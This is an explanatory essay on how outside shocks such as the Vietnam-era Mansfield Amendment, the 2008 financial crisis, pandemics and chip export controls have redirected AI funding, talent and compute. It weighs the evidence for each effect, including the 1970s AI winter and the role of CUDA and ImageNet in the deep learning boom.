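# How pandemics, wars and financial crises have redirected AI development

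## What counts as an outside shock, and how it reaches AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought required human intelligence, such as translating a text, writing a program or recognising a face. Companies and universities build the most capable systems by training large models on data, which takes specialised chips, electricity, skilled researchers and a lot of money. Governments also influence AI development by paying for research, licensing exports and deciding which of the technology's dangers deserve attention.

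AI shares most of these supplies with the rest of the economy. The factories that make its chips also serve phone makers, its investors could buy bonds instead, and its researchers live in countries that sometimes go to war or close their borders. A pandemic, a war or a financial crisis can therefore change the course of AI even when nobody involved was thinking about AI. It is usually hard to tell how much of a change the event caused and how much was already under way.

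### What makes a shock an outside one

An outside shock is a sudden event that affects AI development but that AI development did not cause. Economists define shocks more strictly. In *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, Ramey (2016) requires a shock to originate outside the system under study, to be independent of other shocks, and to be either unexpected or news about something still to come.

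Hardly any war or crisis clearly meets all of these criteria, partly because whether an event counts as "outside" depends on where one draws the boundary. Ramey gives the example of a geopolitical event that leads to a war, to which the treasury and the central bank then respond. An economist would call the event the shock. A political scientist may see it as the result of earlier politics, and if a change in rainfall started the war, then the rainfall was the shock.

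If AI development includes the laboratories, their suppliers and investors, and the officials who deal with AI, shocks can be more or less external to it. AI played no part in causing the COVID-19 virus or the inflation that led central banks to raise interest rates in 2022. A rate rise would be a less clear case in a year when data-centre construction was itself driving up prices. American chip export rules are much less external. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export licensing agency, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The reasons given in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) include the use of such chips for AI and China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The rule came from outside the Chinese laboratories, but it is only partly an outside shock because progress in AI had helped to bring it about.

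Governments also respond to shocks, and the response may affect AI more than the original event. In a pandemic, for example, policymakers decide whether to close universities and where to set interest rates. Ramey treats such policies as consequences of the first shock rather than as further shocks, which is right for measuring the total effect of a pandemic. For planning, however, this treatment obscures the fact that another government facing the same virus could have chosen differently.

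### Four channels

A shock reaches AI development by changing the supply of something the field needs. The most tangible of these needs is compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped Chinese customers 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip. New US export controls then almost entirely closed that market.

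The supply of talent changes when skilled people move, as when tens of thousands of Russian technology workers left their country after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Money becomes scarcer when interest rates rise, because investors who can earn a good return on safe bonds have less reason to back a young company without profits.

The remaining channel is safety priorities, meaning which AI risks companies, funders and governments work on and how much they spend on them. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The British government then centralised its response to cyberattacks, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. Although WannaCry did not involve AI, an attack like it can make automated hacking a higher priority than other AI risks.

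Whatever the channel, a shock can redirect a field without slowing it. It can change the pace of work, as a memory shortage does when every laboratory has to wait. It can also change where the work happens. As Chinese purchases of high-bandwidth memory collapsed, American chip designers increased theirs, and by the second half of 2025 they were taking nearly the whole supply. The mix of work changes if researchers drop other projects to model an epidemic. A shock can also change who does the work, since a company with large reserves may survive a credit crunch that bankrupts its smaller rivals. A worldwide total, such as annual spending on AI, reflects only the change of pace, so it could stay the same even if a shock moved half the field to another country.

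### The path of an AI chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most AI chips, and most of these chips are GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the logic (the part that calculates) on silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the most advanced work of this kind. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and from Micron, an American company. TSMC then packages the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon dense with wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot connect them closely enough. The finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which belong to hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that dominate cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that the logic is made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks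 before, so an accident at the foundry would reduce deliveries of new chips about four months later. The compute stock, all the AI chips already in use, would keep running.

Several of these steps have very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which regulators use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

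| Step or input | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centres | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu argues that higher prices for mineral inputs pose little danger compared with losing the supply altogether. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only 0.1 per cent to that cost, but the chip could not be made without any gallium.

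The effect of a shortage also depends on who else buys the scarce input. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big AI chip designers consumed over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. In a mild shortage of logic, they can outbid phone and laptop makers. They have almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging, so more supply has to wait for more factories.

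TSMC is slowly spreading some of this production to the United States. In July 2026, Nvidia's Arizona-made Blackwell chips still went to Taiwan for packaging (James, 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*). On 4 December, TSMC added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already committed to its American operations (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). It plans 12 factories at the Arizona site, at least two of them for packaging, but was only breaking ground on the fifth when it announced the new investment. In January 2026, the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming forecast that the American share of TSMC's most advanced production would be under 15% in 2029 (IntelliNews, 2026, *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected*). The forecast predates the latest commitment, but a factory begun in December 2026 can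 do little to change the figure for 2029.

### Focusing events

Safety priorities depend on attention, whereas a factory fire affects compute whether or not anyone hears of it. Political scientists call events that attract this attention "focusing events". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to John Kingdon, who in 1984 applied it to a crisis or disaster that brings a neglected problem to the attention of people in government. In 1997, Thomas Birkland more narrowly defined a "potential focusing event" as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls or could fall on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

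Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get at least as much attention but seldom change the law, because the subject is so divisive that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

Scholars disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event, largely because they differ on how strictly to apply Birkland's classic definition. DeLeo and colleagues say it does not fit, since experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* presents it as a prime example. A looser definition is more useful for AI, where the interesting question is whether priorities changed. It covers any rare and visible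 harm that draws public attention and makes new policy possible. Chatham House uses the term in much the same way, and adds that the chance to make new policy passes as attention shifts.

Some events are both focusing events and outside shocks, but others are only one of the two. A rise in interest rates is an outside shock that doesn't draw attention to the dangers of AI, while an accident caused by an AI system could be a focusing event but would not be an outside shock.

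### Telling an effect from a trend

Suppose investment in a country's AI companies rises by 40% in a year of crisis, from 100 to 140. If it had already been growing by 30% a year, it would have reached 130 without the crisis. That leaves 10 of the 40 points to attribute to the crisis, making investment about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been.

The 130 is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the shock. Nobody can observe it, so every estimate of the shock's effect depends on a method for estimating the counterfactual. The easiest method is to extend the earlier trend, but this is weak where growth was uneven. If yearly growth had been swinging between 15% and 45%, a year of 40% growth would need no special explanation.

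Comparison with a group that the shock missed gives a better estimate. Suppose a neighbouring country untouched by the crisis had also been growing at 30%, and this year grew by 36%. Something common to both countries, perhaps cheaper chips, then accounts for 6 of the 10 extra points and the crisis for 4. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have kept growing alike, and that the crisis did not affect the neighbour. If investors pulled money out of the neighbour to put it into the crisis country's companies, the neighbour would have grown by more than 36% without the crisis, and 4 points overstates the crisis's effect.

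A pandemic reaches everywhere, so one can only compare places hit to different degrees. Suppose the two halves of the crisis country began the year with equal investment. Offices closed for 4 weeks in one half, where investment grew by 38%, and for 12 weeks in the other, where it grew by 42%. Each extra week of closure goes with an extra half a percentage point of growth, so with no closure one would expect 36%, again 4 points below the national 40%. This estimate extrapolates beyond the closures observed, and the two halves may have differed in other ways. The method also can't detect anything that affected both halves equally, such as a cut in the national interest rate, and in a real crisis such shared effects could account for most of the total.

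Ramey's requirement that a shock be a surprise matters for all of these comparisons. Buyers who expect an export ban stock up, so the "before" figure already includes part of the shock's effect. Some of the memory that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 may have been stockpiled for this reason, in which case comparing January's shipments with December's would exaggerate how much the controls reduced them. Ramey also warns against relying on a good story about why an event happened. If a government cuts its budget because it expects slow growth, those cuts cannot show how budget cuts affect growth, however well the archives document them.

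### Separating AI shocks from global ones

Share prices provide far more observations than a handful of historical episodes. In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) used the daily closing prices of 15 American companies with a stake in AI, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Tesla, from March 2004 to March 2024. Campos-Martins first removed the part of each day's return explained by the general market, the sample average and the stock's own previous return, then divided the remainder, that day's surprise, by the size expected from the stock's recent volatility and squared the result. The final number averages one. When it is far above one for many of the stocks on the same day, a shock has moved them all, whether up or down.

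A common factor *f*, which averages one, measures how hard a shock hits stocks on a given day. It multiplies the variance of a stock's unexpected price moves by 1 + *s*(*f* − 1), where *s*, between 0 and 1, is that stock's sensitivity. For a stock with a sensitivity of 0.3, the variance on a day when *f* is 36.5 is about 12 times the usual level, and price swings are about 3.4 times as large.

Such a day may have nothing to do with AI, so the method has two steps. Campos-Martins first estimates the factor on the AI stocks together with funds that cover every sector of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, to find the days that shook the whole market. Campos-Martins then scales those days down, estimates the factor again on the AI stocks alone, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The correction works on 18 March 2020, early in the pandemic, when the AI stocks fell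 5.4% on average and the S&P 500 fell 5.3%. It removes that day from the 20 largest shocks. It also moves 12 July 2018 from fifteenth place to third.

The link between the surviving days and AI is less certain. Campos-Martins concedes that news to match the largest shocks is hard to find, and connects 12 July 2018 with an Accenture software-testing product and the launch of a European AI alliance, neither of which looks big enough. The paper links the second-largest shock, on 24 July 2020, to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, but Intel's shares also fell about 16% that day after the company announced a delay to its next generation of chips. Nvidia's sensitivity to the supposedly AI-specific factor is only 0.034, and Tesla's and Salesforce's are zero. Campos-Martins calls the zeros surprising, and the measure needs more work if shares in the leading maker of AI chips barely respond to it.

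The method also sorts shocks by whose shares moved, not by where the shock came from. A government ban on exporting AI chips would hit chip designers and spare electricity companies, so it would count as AI-specific even if the AI industry had done little to cause it. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, instead uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to build four measures of AI risk. Only exposure to news about misinformation was reliably related to share returns. Sorting by subject gets closer to causes, but Campos-Martins points out that newspapers tend to reflect what people fear might happen, not necessarily what has happened.

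## The Vietnam War and American funding for AI, 1969 to 1974

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense paid for most American AI research and attached few conditions. In 1969, amid protests against the Vietnam War, Congress barred the military from supporting research that had no direct military use. The law changed how AI laboratories had to justify their work, but there is much less evidence that it reduced their funding. A common account holds that it cut their funding severely and helped to bring on the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest that a 2014 version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates to 1974–80.

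### ARPA's open-ended grants

The money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department set up in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Van Atta writes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that Sputnik was not especially significant as technology but had a massive psychological and political impact. ARPA was established four months after the launch and first worked on rockets, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. It became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972.

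In 1962 ARPA opened a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, under J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider thought AI was a key to better command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces, and he interpreted that purpose broadly enough to fund work on proving theorems and understanding language. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Project MAC, a large computing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, roughly $770,000 a year, with few specific objectives. At Stanford, a larger allocation in 1965 paid for better computers and five team projects. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, the third main centre, later recalled that support like ARPA's "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

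ARPA's generosity left the field dependent on one funder. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 article by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, repeats an estimate that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. ARPA made its AI grants without formal competitive review. The laboratories needed expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so they could not easily have replaced ARPA's money.

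### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s, opponents of the war were also protesting against the military's role in universities. ARPA directly supported American combat efforts in Vietnam through a classified programme called Project AGILE, but the protesters also objected to laboratories with no such role. At MIT, they forced Marvin Minsky's AI group to work behind locked doors and barricades.

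Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield turned part of this complaint into law. Section 203 of the defence procurement act of 19 November 1969 forbade the military to spend the act's funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Defense Department then told its services and agencies to review every active project and end those that failed the test. At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970).

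| Reviewing body | Basic research projects | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of that year's funds, about 2% of the military's budget for basic research. The services had already committed most of that money, so only $2.2 million could still be cancelled. GAO warned that a single year's figure understated the loss, because most research projects received their money in instalments over several years, and many of the disqualified ones would probably have received more.

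The Pentagon issued no common criteria, and officials told the auditors that almost any project could pass if someone described it in the right words. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. ARPA asked only that each project have at least one military application. The auditors doubted some of ARPA's choices. They thought, for example, that a $9.6 million effort at two universities to build computer tools for behavioural scientists belonged with the civilian National Science Foundation.

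Section 203 covered only the funds for fiscal 1970, which ended seven months after the act passed. Congress softened the wording in later years and eventually repealed it. In January 1970 ARPA's director issued a rule with no expiry date, requiring every request for a new or extended project to include a section on its relevance to the agency's military mission. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of the computing office, argues that the amendment did lasting harm by moving the agency from basic research towards applications. Alan Blue, an administrator there, said the work went from "undirected research at the start" to "supposedly totally relevant research at the end".

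Part of that change came about two years before the amendment. ARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, soon after taking over, because they wanted more research of real military importance. The war might have encouraged that review. The director said section 203 repeated criteria the agency already used, and that its main effect was to make managers write down each project's relevance.

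Haigh dates the amendment's restriction to 1973, although the GAO had audited compliance with it by June 1970. The later date puts the restriction in the same year as a damaging British report on AI, which makes it look as if the two quickly caused an AI winter beginning in 1974.

### What the laboratories lost and kept

The National Research Council concluded that ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", while demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. The council gives no annual totals for the three laboratories, and its tables of federal AI spending start in 1984. Its conclusion is therefore an informed judgement, and one laboratory's funding could still have fallen sharply in a single year.

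More detailed records survive for Stanford as a whole. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, examined all 111 military contracts active there on 9 February 1971, worth $14.1 million across every field. They found that the amendment had not significantly changed the nature of the work. But most of the contracts were older than the amendment, so they provided little evidence about proposals that the military had since refused or that researchers had never written.

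The study shows more about how research acquired a military purpose on paper. Faculty members seldom described one in their proposals. Pentagon staff wrote the relevance statements, often for a file that the researchers did not control. In one case the Army justified a study of disordered semiconductors by its value for night-vision devices, and the Stanford physicist in charge replied that there was "absolutely no connection". The Army's contract monitor defended the statement, saying it recorded why the Army had been funding such work before the amendment. Both men could be sincere, since the monitor was describing the Army's reasons for funding the experiment rather than the experiment itself.

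AI work survived in a similar way. Stanford developed DENDRAL, a program that deduced the structure of organic molecules from chemical data, over almost ten years from 1965, partly with ARPA's money. Informal grant-making also continued. The historians Roland and Shiman, quoted by the Good Science Project, describe managers in the 1960s and 1970s soliciting proposals through direct contact with researchers, a practice that new contracting laws ended in the 1980s. The clearest loss was in robotics, where the Stanford Research Institute had built a mobile robot called Shakey and had committed heavily to the field. ARPA moved money away from robotics after 1973, more because of AI's reputation than because of the Mansfield Amendment.

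### Other explanations for the winter

Accounts of the decline in AI funding often cite ARPA's speech-understanding programme. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of the computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could follow continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. Advisers cut the goal to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to meeting the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance. Some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, though Licklider thought it had met its main objectives. The agency refused to pay for a planned second phase.

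Wikipedia's article says DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year grant to Carnegie Mellon in 1974, but $3 million was the annual budget of the whole programme, which five main groups shared. According to the National Research Council, the programme ran for its full five years. Disappointment with it would then have come in about 1976, too late to start an AI winter in 1974. Until then, the programme added substantially to AI funding, with an annual budget almost four times what Project MAC had spent on AI each year.

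The Lighthill report has a better claim, at least in Britain. The Science Research Council commissioned it from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in AI, and received it in 1973. Lighthill supported industrial automation and computer studies of the brain but saw little merit in a general science of machine intelligence that would join them. One of his objections was "combinatorial explosion". A program choosing among 10 options at each of 10 steps faces 10 billion sequences, and every further step multiplies the number by 10, so methods that solve toy problems can fail on real ones. John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning.

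British AI research shrank to a few universities and did not revive on a large scale until 1983. But Haigh writes that the council wanted Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

Lighthill's report prompted the Pentagon to set up a panel, the American Study Group, which raised some of the same doubts. The National Research Council credits the two reviews with the move out of robotics and towards "mission-oriented direct research, rather than basic undirected research", a phrase it takes from a 1982 work by Fleck. Wikipedia's article uses the same words to describe what the Mansfield Amendment required, though they are not in section 203. Its readers will therefore blame the war for a change that the council attributes to scientific criticism. Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, gave a different account from the council's,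 saying of Lighthill's report that "it didn't affect this country".

The field's own promises made this criticism more damaging. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be able to perform any human function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later described how some colleagues had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal. He also said he had heard that some people at the agency wanted to teach certain researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million-a-year contracts to almost nothing. This account is second-hand and hard to reconcile with the council's finding that overall funding held up, though it may well describe the mood. Newell remembered George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, arguing that the agency had spent $35 million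 getting the field started and that it was time for the field to deliver.

Researchers could also lose funding for reasons unrelated to war, such as failing to deliver what they had promised. In 1966, three years before the Mansfield Amendment, a government-sponsored committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for it largely ended.

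### How much the war explains

It is also doubtful that AI as a whole had a winter in the 1970s. Haigh counted members of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. There were 1,241 in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Over those nine years the association grew by less than half. Joining a society costs little, so these numbers measure interest better than research budgets. They are still hard to reconcile with a collapse like the one after the 1980s boom. Haigh's later article *Between the Booms* reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point in about 1999. Haigh suspects that the cuts of the 1970s fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs.

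Comparisons with Britain and with nuclear physics help to separate the effect of the Mansfield Amendment from that of disappointment with AI. Britain had no such amendment, yet its AI research suffered more than America's. Doubts about AI were evidently enough to cause severe cuts, although Michie's quarrels make Britain an imperfect comparison. The Air Force's nuclear physics programme had none of AI's reputation for exaggeration, but it lost 26 of its 27 projects under the amendment. The amendment could therefore destroy a field's military funding where reviewers applied it strictly, but ARPA's reviewers did not, and the agency continued to fund AI.

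ARPA would probably have moved towards applications even without the Mansfield Amendment, though with less paperwork and perhaps more slowly. Its leaders had begun this shift in 1967, and Heilmeier's impatience did not depend on a law that had covered only one year's funds. Overpromising can be blamed more than the amendment for the hostility of the mid-1970s. Lighthill's report explains much of the decline in Britain but, outside robotics, little of the decline in the United States.

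The shift toward applications eventually brought AI more money. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, a ten-year, $1 billion plan built around a pilot's assistant, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing air battles. Federal AI funding rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share going to applied research rose from 58% to 69%.

The speech programme influenced later work for longer than its critics expected. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker had used the programme to develop a statistical method that predicted which words were likely to follow one another, rather than giving a computer the rules of English. They took the method to IBM, which was funding similar work with its own money, and later founded a company, Dragon Systems. DARPA gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986, and in 1997 Dragon began selling a program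 that could take dictation at a natural pace.

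## The 2008 financial crisis

In the years before 2008, American lenders made many risky home loans, and banks around the world bought investments built on them. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, nobody knew which banks would bear the losses. The United States entered a recession in December 2007. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the insurer AIG nearly did, and banks in many countries almost stopped lending to one another. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide loss of asset value at more than $2 trillion. Governments and central banks responded with emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts.

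The deep learning boom began four years later. Deep learning trains neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple calculations. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever of the University of Toronto won a photograph recognition contest with a network called AlexNet. AlexNet's five guesses for each photograph included the right answer 85% of the time, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits the result to neural networks, Nvidia's GPUs and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures.

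The crisis helped cause this boom only if it changed the supply of money, people or computing power and that change reached deep learning. A claim that it did is well supported if there is good evidence for both steps, plausible if there is good evidence for one and a sensible mechanism for the other, and conjecture if there is less than that.

### Stimulus grants and cheap capital

The best-documented change was in public research funding. On 17 February 2009 President Obama signed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a spending package to revive the economy. It gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) $3 billion on top of a regular annual budget of about $6.5 billion. NSF's *FY 2009 American Recovery and Reinvestment Act Appropriations* allots $235 million of this to computer science, raising that field's NSF funds for the year by 41%.

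By the end of September 2009, NSF had made 4,599 stimulus awards and the share of all proposals it funded had risen from 25% to 32%, according to its *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009*. Among researchers who had never held an NSF grant, the success rate rose from 23% in 2008 to 29% in 2009. NSF estimated that without the stimulus it would have fallen to about 19%, which implies that the stimulus raised their 2009 success rate by about 10 percentage points, more than the 6-point rise from 2008.

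In a letter published in March 2009, Jeannette Wing, who headed NSF's computing division, said she expected to fund nearly 30% of computing proposals and so retain talent "in these trying times" (NSF, 2009). Stimulus awards ran for 2.9 years on average, long enough for many to last into 2012. Some paid for computer vision, including an NSF grant for software that would use social networks to help interpret the photographs people share online.

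The stimulus is harder to connect to AlexNet, whose inventors worked in Canada. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, won an NSF grant in July 2009, but the NSF's description of it concerns recognizing events in pictures and does not mention the stimulus. Li had started ImageNet two years before the stimulus. Stimulus grants plausibly enlarged the group of American researchers who could take up deep learning after 2012, but the idea that the grants helped start the boom is conjecture.

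Private funding, by contrast, fell at first. American venture capital, which buys shares in young companies, dropped by roughly a third in 2009 and took until about 2011 to regain its 2008 level. The crisis initially made AI companies harder to start.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its main interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. It then raised the rate slowly to just under 2.5%, and cut it to near zero again when the pandemic arrived in 2020. To an investor who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a payment of $100 million ten years from now is worth about $61 million today. At 1%, it is worth about $91 million. Low rates therefore favoured companies whose profits were far in the future, including most AI start-ups.

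Low interest rates also favour similar companies outside AI, so they cannot explain why investors chose AI. Japan had kept its rates close to zero for most years since 1999 without a comparable start-up boom. Early advances in deep learning did not need cheap capital either. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards, and Google bought its inventors' company within months for $44 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Cheap money plausibly increased the scale of AI investment later in the 2010s, although interest rates had been falling since the 1980s and would probably have been fairly low even without the crisis.

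### Talent leaving finance

People who think the crisis sent talent to technology companies usually cite the jobs that graduates of famous universities took. Marginal Revolution's *The reallocation of talent in the American economy* (2015) repeats *New York Times* figures for MIT, and Poets&Quants (2019) gives figures for Columbia's business school.

| Graduates | Years compared | Finance | Technology |
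|---|---|---|---|
| MIT undergraduates | 2006 and 2013 | 31% to 9.9% | 10.5% to 28.1% (software only) |
| Columbia MBAs | 2008 and 2018 | 55.6% to 32.2% | 5.6% to 15.7% |

These large changes do not show that the kind of people who once went to banks were now going to software companies. At Columbia, consulting gained more than technology, rising from 22.2% to 33.6%. Technology firms were also becoming more attractive for reasons other than the crisis. A recruiter in CNNMoney's *After the crisis, Silicon Valley overtook Wall Street as the place to be* (2018) contrasts Wall Street's rigid hierarchy with the flexibility and creativity of technology jobs.

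*Are the "Best and Brightest" Going into Finance?* (Shu, 2014) examined the records of 6,521 people who graduated from MIT between 2006 and 2012. The lost finance jobs were mostly in less quantitative work such as investment banking. Some scientists and engineers in the class of 2009 stayed in finance by switching to trading or hedge funds. Among the classes of 2010 to 2012, only students of management or economics without a science or engineering degree became significantly less likely to enter finance. They mostly entered other non-technical industries or had neither a job nor a place in graduate school. Few of these students were likely to have built neural networks.

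The crisis may have had more effect on what students chose to study. The first draft of Shu's *Are the "best and brightest" going into finance?* found no such change, but a later version concluded that the crisis led some MIT students to choose science or engineering over management. *Up in STEM, Down in Business* (Liu, Sun and Winters, 2017) found the same pattern in a large national survey, where business degrees fell mainly in finance and management. They suggest that students expected fewer jobs in finance and also thought less of the profession after the bailouts. A student who chose computer science in 2009 would have graduated around 2012 or 2013, too late to help with AlexNet but in time for the hiring that followed.

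Among people already at work, technical talent continued to move into finance after the crisis. Marin and Vona (2023), in *Finance and the reallocation of scientific, engineering and mathematical talent*, measured the hours that science and engineering graduates worked in each American industry. Finance's share of those hours grew over the long run, and grew faster between 2009 and 2019. This is compatible with the figures for new graduates if banks were hiring fewer young generalists and more programmers and mathematicians. The crisis plausibly increased the later supply of technical graduates, but the best evidence is against the claim that it drove existing technical workers out of finance and into technology.

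A recession can also turn would-be employees into founders. For *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Hacamo and Kleiner (2020) collected the career histories of about 640,000 skilled American workers from LinkedIn. They compared people of the same sex who had studied the same subject at the same college but graduated a year apart. Students choose a college years before they graduate and cannot foresee what the job market in their state will be like when they finish, so the conditions they graduate into are partly a matter of chance.

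Hacamo and Kleiner found that a rise of 10 percentage points in a state's unemployment rate increased the share of graduates who founded a company by 2.1 points, from a normal level of 2.2%. National unemployment rose by about 5 points in the crisis, which by the same estimate means roughly one extra founder for every hundred graduates. Of all the companies in their sample, 15% raised venture capital, nearly five times the usual rate for new firms. Companies founded by these "forced entrepreneurs" were more likely than others to survive, innovate and attract venture capital (Hacamo and Kleiner, 2022). In a 2020 draft, the researchers suggested that bad job markets push able but cautious people into starting companies. In the published version, they put more weight on the fact that such markets hit high earners hardest, and that high earners start better companies.

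LinkedIn shows only what people choose to list, so some failed companies are probably missing. The data also cover start-ups in general, not AI companies in particular. There is strong evidence that the recession produced some good technology companies, but whether it produced important AI companies is conjecture.

### Nvidia and CUDA

The crisis threatened to delay deep learning through its effect on computing power. Nvidia's GPUs mostly rendered video game graphics until 2006, when the company announced CUDA, software that let programmers use the chips for other calculations. A programmer using CUDA writes a short program, called a kernel, that the GPU runs on many small processors at once, each working on a different part of the data. The standard method of training a neural network is easy to divide in this way.

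Few customers wanted CUDA at first, and developing it was expensive. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%. The S&P 500 lost about 38% that year, so the wider market decline accounts for perhaps half of Nvidia's fall. The rest reflects the company's own troubles, including investors' doubts about CUDA.

Nvidia could still pay for CUDA from its sales of graphics chips after its share price fell, but the lower price made the company cheaper to buy. Its directors worried about corporate raiders, investors who take over a weak company and often cut its costs. CUDA would have been an obvious thing to cut, especially as downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, kept funding it because he believed it would enlarge the market for supercomputing.

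In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech. Surprised by how well it worked, Hinton told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused. Krizhevsky later trained AlexNet on two Nvidia cards in five or six days. Understanding AI estimates that the cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only a hundred times faster, six days of training would have taken 600 days on an ordinary processor, and researchers usually have to train a network many times before it works well.

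If Nvidia had dropped CUDA in early 2009, researchers could have turned to OpenCL, a new standard for programming chips from different makers, or connected large numbers of ordinary processors. Google could have afforded all those processors much more easily than a small group in Toronto. There is good evidence that CUDA made it possible for AlexNet to appear when it did, and the crisis plausibly put CUDA at risk. Any estimate of the delay if Huang had dropped CUDA is conjecture, though a year or two seems more likely than ten.

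### The people who labelled ImageNet

ImageNet eventually held 14 million pictures sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. Li's team at Princeton first planned to have students check the pictures. For 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, having three people check every picture at two a second would have taken 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break, according to slides on the project's history (ImageNet, 2017).

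Li then learned of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier where people do small tasks for small payments. Through it, 49,000 people in 167 countries worked on ImageNet between 2007 and 2010.

The recession fell within those years and could have enlarged this workforce, since people who lose their jobs look for other income. No study appears to have tested this. Mechanical Turk was new and would have gained workers anyway, so a good test would check whether more people joined in places where unemployment rose most.

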